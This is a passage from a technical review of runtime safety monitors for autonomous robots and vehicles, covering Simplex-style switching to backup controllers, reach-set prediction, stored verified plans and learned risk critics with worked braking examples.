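If the monitor requires the backup to reach the safe set within the prediction horizon, a horizon that is too short makes the backup take over unnecessarily. In three seconds the vehicle can brake to a halt only from 15 m/s or less, so with a three-second horizon the backup would take over at 20 m/s even 500 m from the wall.

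Some systems, such as fixed-wing aircraft, can't stay safe by stopping. For a group of these aircraft, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, suggest flying in circles that don't intersect while a person works out what to do. In their simulations of robots moving in two dimensions, a plan counts as safe indefinitely if the robots end it moving in straight lines that never cross. This condition isn't quite sufficient, because the robots must stay 1.7 units apart and two robots could pass each other on parallel lines 1 unit apart. The robots' backup makes them spread outwards, so this probably made no difference in the experiments. Calculating the smallest future distance between each pair would fix the problem.

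### From one path to a reach set

A single simulated path is right only if the measurements and the model are exact. Suppose the speed reading may be off by 0.5 m/s, and the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s² depending on how wet the road is. At a reading of 20 m/s, the vehicle may need anywhere from 38 m to 52.5 m to stop. The monitor therefore has to compute a *reach set*, which contains every state the system could be in at each moment given bounded errors and disturbances. The task policy stays in control only if the whole set satisfies the constraints and ends in the small safe set.

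Reach sets grow with the prediction horizon for two reasons. Uncertainty accumulates, so a speed error of 0.5 m/s becomes a position error of 0.5 m after one second and 2 m after four. The wrapping effect also makes the computed enclosure larger than the true set. If any part of the enclosure touches the wall, the monitor hands control to the backup, even when no real path would touch it.

Mehmood and colleagues tried this with seven robots, whose positions and velocities make up 28 state variables. They enclosed the states in *zonotopes*, which are boxes that a linear map has stretched and tilted. Computing the set on a laptop took about 1.5 milliseconds with errors of up to 0.1 in each robot's position and velocity, and about 2 milliseconds with small random disturbances at every step instead.

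The growth of the set is a bigger problem than the computing time. Each plan lasts 12 steps of 0.3 seconds, and by the end each robot's position is uncertain by 0.46. The distance between two robots is then uncertain by 0.92, more than half the required separation. The set grows this much because the plan is a fixed list of commands that doesn't correct errors. A backup that measures and corrects its path would keep the set smaller, provided the simulation includes those corrections.

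### Refining the answer until time runs out

The original Simplex designs used an ellipse of recoverable states. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014) argue in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability* that this is too restrictive. The ellipse leaves out all states in which the backup would have to use its full force, and its shape fits badly in high dimensions. The largest circle inside a square covers 79% of it, but the ten-dimensional equivalent covers only 0.25%. Their monitor lets the system leave the ellipse as long as the backup is certain to bring it back without breaking a constraint. The ellipse becomes the small safe set, so the simulation has to run only until the system reaches it.

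Their algorithm encloses the possible states in a box. The designer supplies a function that bounds how fast the state can change in a given region, and the algorithm uses it to move each face of the box outwards by the farthest the state could move in a short time step. It repeats this to the end of the horizon, then halves the step and starts again to get a tighter result, until the time for the check runs out. Each pass has a limited number of steps, so the designer can make sure the first pass always finishes. If a cycle runs slowly, the result is coarser, which may cause a needless handover but not a missed one.

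They tested this on an inverted pendulum with four state variables and limited motor force. The region in which the task policy could act grew by 227%, and the largest possible gain, estimated by simulation, was 247%. The journal version, *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design* (2016) by Johnson, Bak, Caccamo and Sha, describes the region as over twice as large, so the percentages may refer to its total size rather than the increase. On either reading, the region reached more than 90% of its largest possible size. The same paper reports that the algorithm ran on ARM processors and Atmel AVR microcontrollers, which have very limited computing power.

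Drones need faster checks. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan flew two 700-gram quadrotors whose task policy sent both to the same point. The backup acts like springs that hold the drones 1 m apart both horizontally and vertically. A hundred times per second, the software computes a box for each of nine moments in the next second. Each box contains every state the pair could reach by that moment under the backup, and at least one box must lie entirely inside a small ellipse of safe states. The drones stayed apart, and a check usually took 2.5 to 3 milliseconds on the onboard computer.

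The method is fast because it splits the equations of motion into increasing and decreasing parts, so one simulation of a system twice the size gives the upper and lower corners of every box. The design filters the proposed command rather than switching controllers, but a switching monitor could use the same prediction.

The method scales poorly because the software evaluates the safety margin at every corner of the box. Eight state variables give 256 corners. A third drone would add five variables in this model and multiply the number of corners by 32. The flight is also weak evidence of how the method handles disturbances. Llanes and colleagues allowed for disturbance accelerations of at most 0.0001 m/s², which would move a drone by a twentieth of a millimetre in one second. Wind causes far larger accelerations, and realistic bounds would have made the boxes larger and the intervention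 earlier.

### Keeping the last plan that passed

The checks so far rely on a backup with a known rule. Many capable backups are planners that solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, and it is very hard to prove that such a planner will always find a safe plan. Black-Box Simplex, the design of Mehmood and colleagues, gets by without that proof because the monitor always holds one complete plan that has already passed the check. One cycle works like this:

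1. The task policy proposes a command.
2. The backup builds a plan that starts with this command and then brings the system to safety.
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan keeps the system safe for ever, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise, the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor removes that command from the list.

The system repeats the last command indefinitely, so that command must be safe to repeat, such as holding the brakes on a stopped vehicle. In the wall example, the plan stored at 45 m is to accelerate for one period and then brake to a halt. The plan proposed in the next cycle fails the check, so the vehicle carries out the rest of the stored plan, which is to brake.

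Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the task policy and the backup do, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only plans that are safe forever. The designer therefore has to trust the monitor and its model instead of the backup.

A monitor that rejects every plan also meets that requirement, so a second proof covers performance. It shows that the task policy's commands always go through if each one leaves the system recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. Real planners meet these conditions only approximately, and each failure causes a needless handover.

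The stored plan also covers the case where a check doesn't finish in time. The monitor can't pass on a new command until the check is complete, and it can't wait long, since a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 2 m every tenth of a second. It therefore stops the check at a time limit and follows the stored plan, which it verified in an earlier cycle. The task policy regains control when a later check verifies a new command in time.

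The same rule covers a task policy or planner that crashes or gets stuck in a loop, as long as the monitor runs on hardware that the crash doesn't affect. With a proven backup, the monitor doesn't need a list of commands. It can start the backup because the last completed check showed that the backup would succeed from the system's current state.

A stored plan can go out of date. If someone leaves a pallet in the vehicle's path after the monitor verifies the plan, that verification no longer holds. If the model is slightly wrong, a vehicle following a fixed list of commands also drifts from the simulated path, and the drift grows with every cycle in which no new plan passes verification.

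### How stored plans performed

In the first test of Black-Box Simplex, seven simulated robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. At step 11 the backup produced a plan in which two paths crossed. The monitor rejected it, and the stored plan kept the robots apart. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected ten plans, but all the robots still reached their targets. No two came closer than 1.724, and the minimum allowed distance was 1.7.

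The second test used simulated F-16s that flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup came from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, with neural networks in place of its very large tables. Its designers had two aircraft in mind, and Mehmood and colleagues deliberately used it for more. They compared the networks acting directly with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, which had to keep the aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart:

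| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone broke the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, both versions were safe, but the networks alone made the aircraft take much wider detours. With fifteen, the aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout that nobody had programmed.

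These results are impressive for a backup that fails on its own. But the check simulated the aircraft with exactly the same equations that moved them, and a margin of half a foot is too small to rely on with real sensors. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so in the 2 seconds between decisions, one processor could simulate about 7 seconds of flight for fifteen aircraft. Crossing the circle takes almost 2 minutes, so a real system would need many processors or much faster code.

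*Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) describes an earlier design in which the plan consists of the task policy's own next few commands. The system simulates these commands until it reaches a region where a backup can keep it safe, then carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the task policy can't supply such a sequence, the system carries out the stored one and the backup takes over permanently, although the paper also allows for giving control back.

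Their constraints can concern the order of events as well as the present state. They write these constraints in *temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must happen before, after or until something else. A small automaton tracks whether the rule is already satisfied, already broken or still undecided, and the monitor includes this status in the state it simulates.

In one test, a person drove a 1/10-scale car by remote control under the rule that it must pass a "clock tower" 2.54 m from the start at more than 2 m/s. The backup could only brake to a stop before the tower. The driver first sent commands that would have met the rule, and the car left the region where the backup could stop it in time. When the driver then sent commands that might have made the car pass too slowly, the monitor replayed the stored earlier commands, and the car passed the tower fast enough.

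Braking at that point would have broken the rule, so a monitor that could only switch to the backup would have had to stop the car much earlier. The system avoided this by delaying every command by a quarter of a second, which gave the monitor a short sequence to check in advance. A driver at ordinary road speeds would hardly accept that delay.

### Adding proved states during operation

A reach-set check that starts from scratch every cycle repeats a lot of work if the system keeps returning to the same places. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) save the results in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, which extends their 2023 conference paper. They start with a precomputed set of recoverable states. When the task policy proposes an action that leads outside the set, the software computes a reach set for the backup from there. If every path leads back into the set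 or settles into a loop of safe states, the software adds all the states it checked to the set, so a quick lookup is enough the next time. The proofs depend only on the backup and the model, so they remain valid if the designer replaces the task policy.

They tested the method on a simulated car on two Formula 1 circuits, where the backup steers to the middle of the road and stops. The first lap needed many new proofs, and later laps needed about 40 each. The software enlarges the starting state into a block before it computes the reach set, so that each proof can cover more states. Larger blocks add more states at once but are harder to prove safe. Over 15,000 cycles without an initial set, the smallest blocks led to 2,945 extensions and 123 handovers, while blocks four times as wide led to 803 extensions and 268 handovers. Most of the extra handovers were presumably unnecessary, since the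 backup was the same.

Computing the initial set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer. A lookup took about 10 milliseconds. A new proof took up to a second, which is too long for a car that has to decide several times per second. Maderbacher and colleagues suggest that the backup take over while a new proof runs in the background, so that the result is ready for the next visit.

If no proof succeeds, the software can search for a patch, a short sequence of commands that leads back into the set, and add it to the backup. Ten simulated laps with this repair method took 4 hours on one circuit and 18 on the other, so the paper recommends making these repairs in a simulator before deployment. The car model also changes speed instantly, so the method would have to work with realistic braking before we could infer much about a real car from the results.

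### Compared with a precomputed set

| | Precomputed set | Prediction at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Long calculation beforehand, then a quick lookup | Less work beforehand, but a simulation or reach set in every cycle |
| Tightness | Leaves out recoverable states that the chosen shape can't cover | Close to the true set for short recoveries, looser for long ones |
| Changed surroundings | Someone or something must update the set | The next check uses the new constraints |
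| Model error | Unused margin may hide it; a correction means recomputing | Less unused margin; a corrected model works from the next cycle |

Predicting at run time most clearly saves computation over testing states in advance when a system has many state variables. Bak and colleagues consider a system with eleven variables and a simulation that takes one microsecond per state. In an hour, a designer could test only about 7 values per variable, which for an angle means one every 51 degrees. Testing 100 values per variable would take 317 million years. A monitor that predicts at run time simulates only the states the system visits.

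It also adapts at once when the surroundings change, because the next simulation includes any new obstacle, such as the pallet in front of the wall. Moving obstacles are harder to handle because the monitor must also predict where they will go. If the monitor assumes that another car will keep its speed, the guarantee no longer holds once that car brakes.

Both approaches can fail if the model is wrong. If the brakes deliver 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, a vehicle that starts braking 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s hits it at 6.3 m/s, whether the 40 m came from a table or a simulation. An ellipse that leaves out many recoverable states makes the backup take over earlier, which can accidentally compensate for such an error. With an accurate prediction, the task policy can keep control until the last recoverable state, so the designer has to add a margin deliberately, as Jäger and colleagues did with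 their delivery robot's longer look-ahead.

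## Thresholds on a learned estimate of risk

If the monitor lacks a fast, accurate model of the system, for example because the robot steers from camera images, it can't predict the backup's path. It can instead use a *risk critic*, a neural network trained on recorded experience to estimate how dangerous an action is in a given state.

The best-known design comes from reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a task by trial and error. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, give each state a cost *c*, which is 1 if the state breaks a constraint and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the first violation. The critic estimates

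*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[Σ γᵏ*c*ₖ],

where *s* is the present state, *a* the proposed action and *c*ₖ the cost *k* steps later. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives distant violations less weight. At most one term of the sum isn't zero, because the episode ends there, so *Q* is a discounted probability between 0 and 1.

Waiting for complete episodes would make training slow. The *Bellman update* lets the network learn from single recorded steps:

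*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) γ E[*Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ the action taken there. Training computes the right-hand side with the current network and moves the left-hand side towards it. With every round, information about a violation travels one step further back along the path that led to it.

The switching rule compares *Q*, the critic's risk estimate for the task policy's proposed action, with a threshold ε. If *Q* is at most ε, the task policy acts. Otherwise, a recovery policy that has learned to choose actions with a low *Q* takes over. The monitor repeats the test at every step, so the same threshold also determines when control returns to the task policy.

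The critic scores an action as well as a state, so the monitor can reject a bad action before the system takes it. *FAITH* (2026), a method for learning tasks under a safety filter, points out that a value for the state alone isn't enough to compare possible actions unless the designer also knows how the system moves.

### Converting a threshold into lead time

A violation that is certain to happen in *k* steps has the value γᵏ. The monitor hands over when this exceeds ε, which means when

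*k* < ln ε / ln γ.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, the handover comes at most 11 steps before the violation, or 0.55 seconds at 20 decisions per second. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it comes at most 119 steps before, or almost 6 seconds. The discount factor therefore has a large effect on the lead time, although it is a training setting.

Suppose the vehicle is driving towards the wall at a constant 20 m/s, where the backup needs 40 m to stop, and a critic has learned what happens if the vehicle keeps going. With γ = 0.9 the backup takes over 11 m from the wall and hits it at 17 m/s. With γ = 0.99 it takes over at 119 m. With γ at about 0.97 it would take over 2 seconds before the collision, which is just enough at this speed, but at 10 m/s it needs only one second. For a predictable system, a threshold on discounted risk therefore behaves like a fixed threshold on time to collision and is right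 at only one speed.

The value also combines the probability of a violation with the time until it occurs. At γ = 0.9, a 30% chance of an immediate violation has a value of 0.30, and a certain violation 11 steps away has a value of 0.31. With ε = 0.3, a 25% chance of a violation never triggers a handover, however close the violation is. Lowering ε to 0.01 would trigger a handover for a 2% chance of an immediate violation, but it would also trigger one 43 steps before a violation that is certain.

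Setting the discount factor γ to 1 would remove the mixture, because *Q* would then be the probability of ever breaking a constraint. But Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted their critic for several values of γ and found that high values spread the estimated risk so widely that safe and unsafe states became hard to tell apart. The threshold also has to be set again for each task. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn on real hardware, uses risk thresholds of 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65 for three manipulation tasks.

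### Which policy's risk the critic estimates

The policy that supplies the next action *a*′ in the Bellman update determines what the critic estimates. This can be the risk of failure under either the task policy alone or the combined system of task policy, monitor and backup, or it can be whether the backup could still recover. Only the estimate for the backup corresponds to the recoverable set.

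| Policy that supplies the next action | What the value estimates | Weakness as a handover condition |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy | Risk if nobody intervenes | Ignores how much time the backup needs |
| Combined system | Risk with the present monitor and backup in place | Relies on later handovers, which rely on the critic |
| Backup | Risk if the backup takes over after this action | Needs recordings of the backup close to its limits |
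| Best possible policy | Risk under ideal control | Too low if the real backup is worse |

A threshold on the task policy's own risk can trigger the switch too early or too late. If the vehicle's task policy always hits the wall eventually, an undiscounted critic assigns a risk of 1 even 500 m from the wall, although the backup could wait more than 20 seconds before taking over. If the task policy usually brakes just in time, the critic assigns a low risk to states from which a weaker backup could no longer stop.

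Recovery RL estimates the risk of the combined system, because the task policy never acts without the monitor and the data come from both policies. The estimate therefore depends on when the monitor switches, which in turn depends on the estimate. Suppose the vehicle is 39 m from the wall at 20 m/s, where full braking can no longer prevent the collision. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.3, a perfectly accurate critic outputs about 0.015, because the collision is still 40 steps away. The monitor keeps the task policy in control until about 10 m from the wall, and the vehicle crashes. The critic's estimate already accounts for the late switch and the crash, so more training wouldn't change anything.

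A critic for the backup with γ = 0.99 works much better here. At 40.5 m the backup can still stop the vehicle. If the task policy keeps its speed for one more step of 0.05 seconds, the vehicle will be at 39.5 m and will collide about 72 steps after the decision. The value of the proposed action is 0.99⁷² = 0.49, while the value of braking is 0, so any threshold between them triggers the handover at the right point. With γ = 0.9 the value of the proposed action would be 0.0005, too small for a real network to distinguish from zero.

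Whether to act on a predicted failure depends on more than the prediction's accuracy. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that their robot arms' chances of recovery varied widely with the available intervention, and they also calculated when stopping and restarting a run is worthwhile. Stopping a run that would fail avoids the rest of that run, but stopping one that would succeed requires a reset and a new attempt. Under their cost model, even an ideal detector that recognises every failure immediately is worth using only if it raises false alarms in no more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful runs. A simple monitor tuned to a 5% false alarm rate did worse than never intervening. However, all the failed runs in this study ran out of time, and many more false alarms are worth accepting if a failure breaks the robot or injures someone.

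### What Recovery RL achieved

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested their rule on six simulated tasks and one physical robot. In four of the simulated tasks, the robot navigated around obstacles, in one of them using only images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, in one case while another arm moved through the workspace. The physical robot, a da Vinci surgical system, had to guide its instrument to within 2 mm of a target without touching obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera.

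Before learning a task, the critic and the recovery policy trained on recordings that included deliberate violations. In the navigation tasks, for instance, a simple program repeatedly drove the robot into the nearest obstacle. Both networks then continued to learn during the task. When the recovery policy intervened, the task policy's training data still listed the action the task policy had proposed, so that it learned what its proposals led to. Without this relabelling, the task policy rarely completed the task.

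The experiments compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both the task and safety, and with one that ignores constraints. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations over all of training was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method in simulation, and 3 times better on the physical robot. The simulated results average ten runs, and the physical results come from three.

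The ratio is higher for safer learning, but it doesn't show that any version was safe enough to use. In the block tasks, the version whose recovery policy planned with a learned model of the motion clearly beat the other methods, while the version whose recovery policy mapped states directly to actions did much worse.

Violations on the basic block task stayed fairly low over a range of ε with γ fixed. The competing methods were more sensitive to their main setting, the penalty for a violation. But the team had tuned γ and ε for each task, and the tuned values imply very short lead times. The table gives them along with the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control. The physical robot used the version without a motion model.

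| Task | γ | ε | Lead time for a certain violation | Violations with recovery already active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps | 86% |
| Maze from images | 0.6 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 58% |
| Block extraction | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps | 98% |
| Block extraction with moving arm | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps | 0% |

Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high percentages encouraging, because the critic had detected the danger and the system could at least have called a person for help. They also note that a handover that comes too late counts as a failure of the recovery policy in these figures. The lead time is 2 to 6 steps, so late handovers may explain a large share of the failures, and a person would hardly have time to help either.

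Such short lead times can work for these robots because several of them have almost no momentum. In two of the navigation tasks, commands set the robot's velocity directly, and the surgical robot moves by small changes of position, so these robots can stop almost at once. A vehicle moving at 20 m/s can't, so these settings would be unsafe for it. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic failed to detect the danger.

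Recovery RL did much worse in an independent benchmark, *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which compared five methods on two driving simulations. In the simpler one, a car earned rewards for driving forwards but had to stay below 1.5 m/s. With Recovery RL, it exceeded the limit in about 187 steps per episode (of at most 500), compared with 7 for a standard penalty method and 5 for the team's own method. In the other simulation, which had traffic and obstacles, Recovery RL had the highest success rate, 78%, but also the most violations.

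Zhang and colleagues blame errors in the estimated risk, which is plausible, since their critic had no recordings of violations to learn from in advance. Their settings, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, imply a lead time of 229 steps, so late handovers are an unlikely cause. Their change to let episodes continue after a violation probably contributed too, because they kept the original Bellman update, in which the value is 1 whenever the cost is 1. So while the car is too fast to get below the limit in one step, every action has the same value, and the recovery policy can't learn that braking is better than accelerating.

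### Training the critic first, and adapting it

Training the critic before the task begins removes the circular dependence between critic and policies. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yuan and Ren (2023) first train the critic on a policy that acts at random. They then train a recovery policy to choose actions that the critic rates as safe. Finally, the task policy learns under the supervision of the critic and recovery policy, which can be reused for other tasks in the same environment.

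The critic now estimates the risk for a driver who steers at random. Such a driver will probably hit the side of a narrow gap, so the critic may rule out gaps that a competent policy could use. In a simulated navigation task, the method still earned more reward and caused fewer violations than learning without constraints.

The team also describes a problem at the threshold. If the target lies behind an obstacle, the task policy drives towards the target and the recovery policy drives away from the obstacle, so the robot can move back and forth on the spot even after training. They reduced violations significantly further by rewarding the task policy for proposing actions close to the recovery action in risky states.

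A critic can also become inaccurate when the robot changes, for example when a motor loses power. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses *meta-learning*, which trains a network on many related problems so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Its critic learned from recordings of simulated robots with different faults, then adapted to an unseen fault with 10 to 100 times less data. This reduced violations by up to a factor of 2 compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance.

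On the navigation tasks, pooling all the recordings worked almost as well, probably because the different dynamics hardly changed which actions were safe. The advantage was clearest for simulated walking robots with a disabled joint. But the small adaptation set for the two-legged robot contained 40,000 steps with 2,400 violations, in which the robot's head hit the floor. A quarter of this data was enough, but performance fell with an eighth. Even a quarter would include several hundred falls if the share of violations stayed the same, which is a lot for a physical robot that has just lost a motor.

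### Comparing the action with the backup's own risk

All the rules so far compare the risk with a fixed number. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, compare it with the risk of handing over at once. The backup takes control if

*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*, μ) > η,

where μ is the backup and η a small threshold. The difference is the *advantage*, here the extra risk of the proposed action.

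The rule differs from a plain threshold mainly in states where the backup can't help. If a violation is likely whichever controller acts, a threshold on *Q* keeps the backup in control for no benefit, while the rule lets the task policy continue because the advantage is close to zero. Wagener and colleagues consider this a strength, since a learning robot can then explore states where a plain threshold would hand control to the backup.

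This can be a weakness for a vehicle. At 39 m from the wall and 20 m/s, with γ = 0.99, braking at once has a risk of about 0.51, and keeping the speed for one more step has a risk of about 0.53. With η = 0.05, the monitor would let the vehicle drive on, although braking would reduce the impact speed to about 3 m/s. The critic counts every collision as equally bad, so its risk estimates don't reflect how severe the impact is. Adding the impact speed to the cost would help.

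The paper proves a bound on safety. The discounted probability of a violation exceeds the estimated risk of the backup from the starting state by at most

(σ + η)/(1 − γ),

where σ measures how far the critic can fall short of a cautious estimate. The backup only has to be safe from the start of the task, not from everywhere. But the division by 1 − γ makes the bound demanding. At γ = 0.99, a threshold of η = 0.01 already adds 1 to the probability, so the bound is empty. With η = 0.0001 it adds 0.01.

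In simulation, a point robot earned rewards for circling fast but had to stay in an area smaller than the circle, and its backup slowed it down. The advantage rule led to far fewer violations during training than three competing methods, and orders of magnitude fewer on a simulated two-legged runner. These critics used a cost that rose as the robot neared the unsafe region, so interventions came earlier than they would have with a 0-or-1 cost.

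One version on the runner used a rule of thumb instead of a proper risk estimate. It caused no violations in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe once the monitor was removed, probably because the monitor had rejected every action in some states and left the task policy no safe alternative to learn. A team that plans to remove the monitor after training should check for this.

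### Learning the worst margin

Discounted probability hides a violation that is certain but distant. Some critics avoid this by learning the Hamilton-Jacobi value function, the smallest future margin under the best control. *When World Models Lie* (2026) gives its Bellman equation:

*V*(*s*) = min{ℓ(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*s*′)},

where ℓ is the present margin and the maximum is over the available actions. For the vehicle at 39 m and 20 m/s the value is −1 m, whether the collision is one second away or ten.

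Reinforcement learning needs a discount to converge reliably, and the usual discounted version is

*V*(*s*) = (1 − γ) ℓ(*s*) + γ min{ℓ(*s*), maxₐ *V*(*s*′)}.

This brings part of the problem back. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps per second, the value at 39 m is about +8 m, because it also includes the large margins at the start of braking. At the true edge of the recoverable set, the value is about 9 m at 20 m/s and 1.2 m at 10 m/s, so no single threshold fits both speeds. Training therefore has to bring γ very close to 1, or the designer has to accept a threshold that is too cautious at low speed.

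In *When World Models Lie*, the value function works inside a *world model*, a network that predicts how a compressed form of the camera images will change. The margin ℓ is a classifier trained on images people labelled as failures. The handover therefore depends on three learned parts (the prediction, the margin and the value), and an error in any of them can change when it happens.

*Agile But Safe* (2024) is an early success on hardware. A four-legged robot runs at up to 3.1 m/s under an agile policy, while a learned value estimates whether it can reach its goal without a collision. When that value crosses a threshold, a recovery policy takes over, and the same value guides its actions. All training took place in simulation, and the robot avoided real obstacles, including a moving pushchair.

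*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) uses a learned value to decide when to switch to the backup controller in a simulated car with more than 40 sensor readings. The switch greatly reduced violations during training but has no formal guarantee. The paper also tests run-time prediction with the learned backup, which suits a designer who has a good simulator.

*Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers a harder task, in which a robot hand with 16 joints turns objects to a requested position without dropping them. In simulation with a rubber duck, the paper compares switching to a learned fallback policy with two gentler methods. One uses the same kind of critic but looks for the action closest to the proposed one that the critic still accepts. The other adds a learned correction to the task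 policy's action and uses no critic at run time.

| Method | Goals reached | Drops | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| Switch to the fallback | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |
| Nearest accepted action, strictest setting shown | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| Learned correction | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |

The switch reduced the share of goals reached by almost 13 percentage points and prevented hardly any drops. The nearest-action method roughly halved the drops with a critic of the same kind, so the critic can't have been useless. Switching abruptly or too late seems a more likely cause of the poor result. The hand has to keep hold of the object throughout, so it can't stop and wait as a vehicle can. Added safety also reduced performance most for the duck, so the switch may compare better on other objects.

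On the physical hand, Chuang and colleagues tested only the learned correction. Across 1,200 goals with motion-capture cameras, it reduced drops from 16 to 4, while the success rate fell from 95.2% to 91.5%.

### Few violations where the decision is made

The critic matters most in states at the edge of the recoverable set, but its training data contain few such states because a competent policy rarely reaches them. A good monitor makes the shortage worse by preventing the violations from which the critic would learn. *FAITH* therefore draws on a large store of old data, so that unsafe and nearly unsafe steps remain available as the task policy improves.

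For block extraction, Thananjeyan and colleagues started with 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 contained violations. The method still worked with 1,000 steps, which would contain about 18 violations at the same rate. Those few examples were enough for a simulated task with one kind of accident, but they would hardly cover the ways a walking robot can fall.

The results of Wagener and colleagues imply that a critic with an error of at most δ everywhere raises σ by up to (1 + γ)δ. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.001 therefore adds up to 0.2 to the bound on the probability of a violation. Actual systems will usually do better than this worst case, but the average test error normally reported from training is a poor guide to the largest error near the edge.

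*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2026) addresses the shortage for a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Its critic estimates whether a fixed balancing policy can bring the robot back to standing still within 3 seconds. The critic uses a fixed horizon instead of a discount, and in its simplest form its value is the probability that the balancing policy fails. The critic stays valid for any task policy because it evaluates only the backup.

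Ordinary test runs start from a few normal postures and cover only a small part of the recoverable states. Outside that part, the network tends to underestimate risk, so the monitor would miss handovers. Placing the simulated robot in arbitrary postures doesn't help, since a small offset can push a foot into the floor and make the simulation's results meaningless. Nearly identical states can also lead to very different outcomes, for example when a foot either grips or slips on contact.

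Their remedy is a second learning system that looks for the missing states:

1. Train the critic on the available runs, together with an estimate of where it is uncertain.
2. Train an explorer that pushes the robot from known states into uncertain ones, while avoiding states that are clearly beyond recovery.
3. Start the balancing policy from the states the explorer found, record whether it recovers, and add these runs to the data.
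4. Repeat until the explorer finds few new states.

The training target combines short predictions with complete runs. Feng and colleagues prove that short predictions alone make the critic slightly too pessimistic when the outcome is partly random, which leads to needless handovers. The complete runs correct this, but they take a lot of resources, so the team uses only a few.

In operation, the balancing policy takes over when either the estimated risk or the uncertainty is too high, and it keeps control until the robot stands still. The team reports much better coverage and accuracy than without exploration, and the monitor worked on the physical robot without further training. However, the explorer finds only what the simulator can produce. A floor more slippery than any in the simulation would lie outside the data, so the handover would depend on the uncertainty estimate.

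## Handing over when the estimates are uncertain

A risk critic learns from recorded experience, so its output is unreliable in states that the recordings don't cover. Suppose a critic was trained only on drives on dry asphalt, and the vehicle is now on gravel, where it can brake at only 2.5 m/s². At 45 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the critic's risk estimate is low, because on asphalt the vehicle would stop within 40 m. On gravel it needs 80 m, so even if it brakes immediately, it hits the wall at 13 m/s.

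A network returns a number for any input, and some errors in unfamiliar states consistently make those states look safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which a world model's training images never showed a simulated car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, because the model could only produce scenes like those in its training data. A value function trained on such predictions rates the approach to the region as safe.

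### Noise and lack of data

Engineers distinguish noise in the world (*aleatoric* uncertainty) from lack of data (*epistemic* uncertainty). If the recordings contain a thousand stops on a damp road, and braking varies between 4 and 5 m/s², the spread is noise. More data won't reduce it, but the model can estimate the range and the monitor can use the lower end. The recordings have no stops on gravel, so the model has no basis for estimating a range there, and more data would help.

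A monitor that confuses noise with a lack of data triggers on ordinary randomness. Seo and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. They trained several networks to make the same prediction and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. One version used the plain spread of the predictions, which includes noise, and another isolated the uncertainty caused by a lack of data. They ran the tests from 1,000 random starting positions.

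| What triggers the fallback | Success | Failure | Timeout | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Predicted failure only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Predicted failure or plain spread | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Predicted failure or lack of data | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Handing over based on the plain spread of the estimates gave the fewest failures, but the arm ran out of time in more than a quarter of the runs. Using only the uncertainty caused by a lack of data kept most of the safety gain, and far fewer runs timed out.

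### How to measure lack of data, and what it costs

**Ensembles.** The networks in an *ensemble* start from different random weights and learn from the same data. They agree where the data determine the answer and tend to differ elsewhere. In the design of Seo and colleagues, each network outputs a bell curve, and the uncertainty is

*u* = *H*(average of the curves) − average of *H*(each curve),

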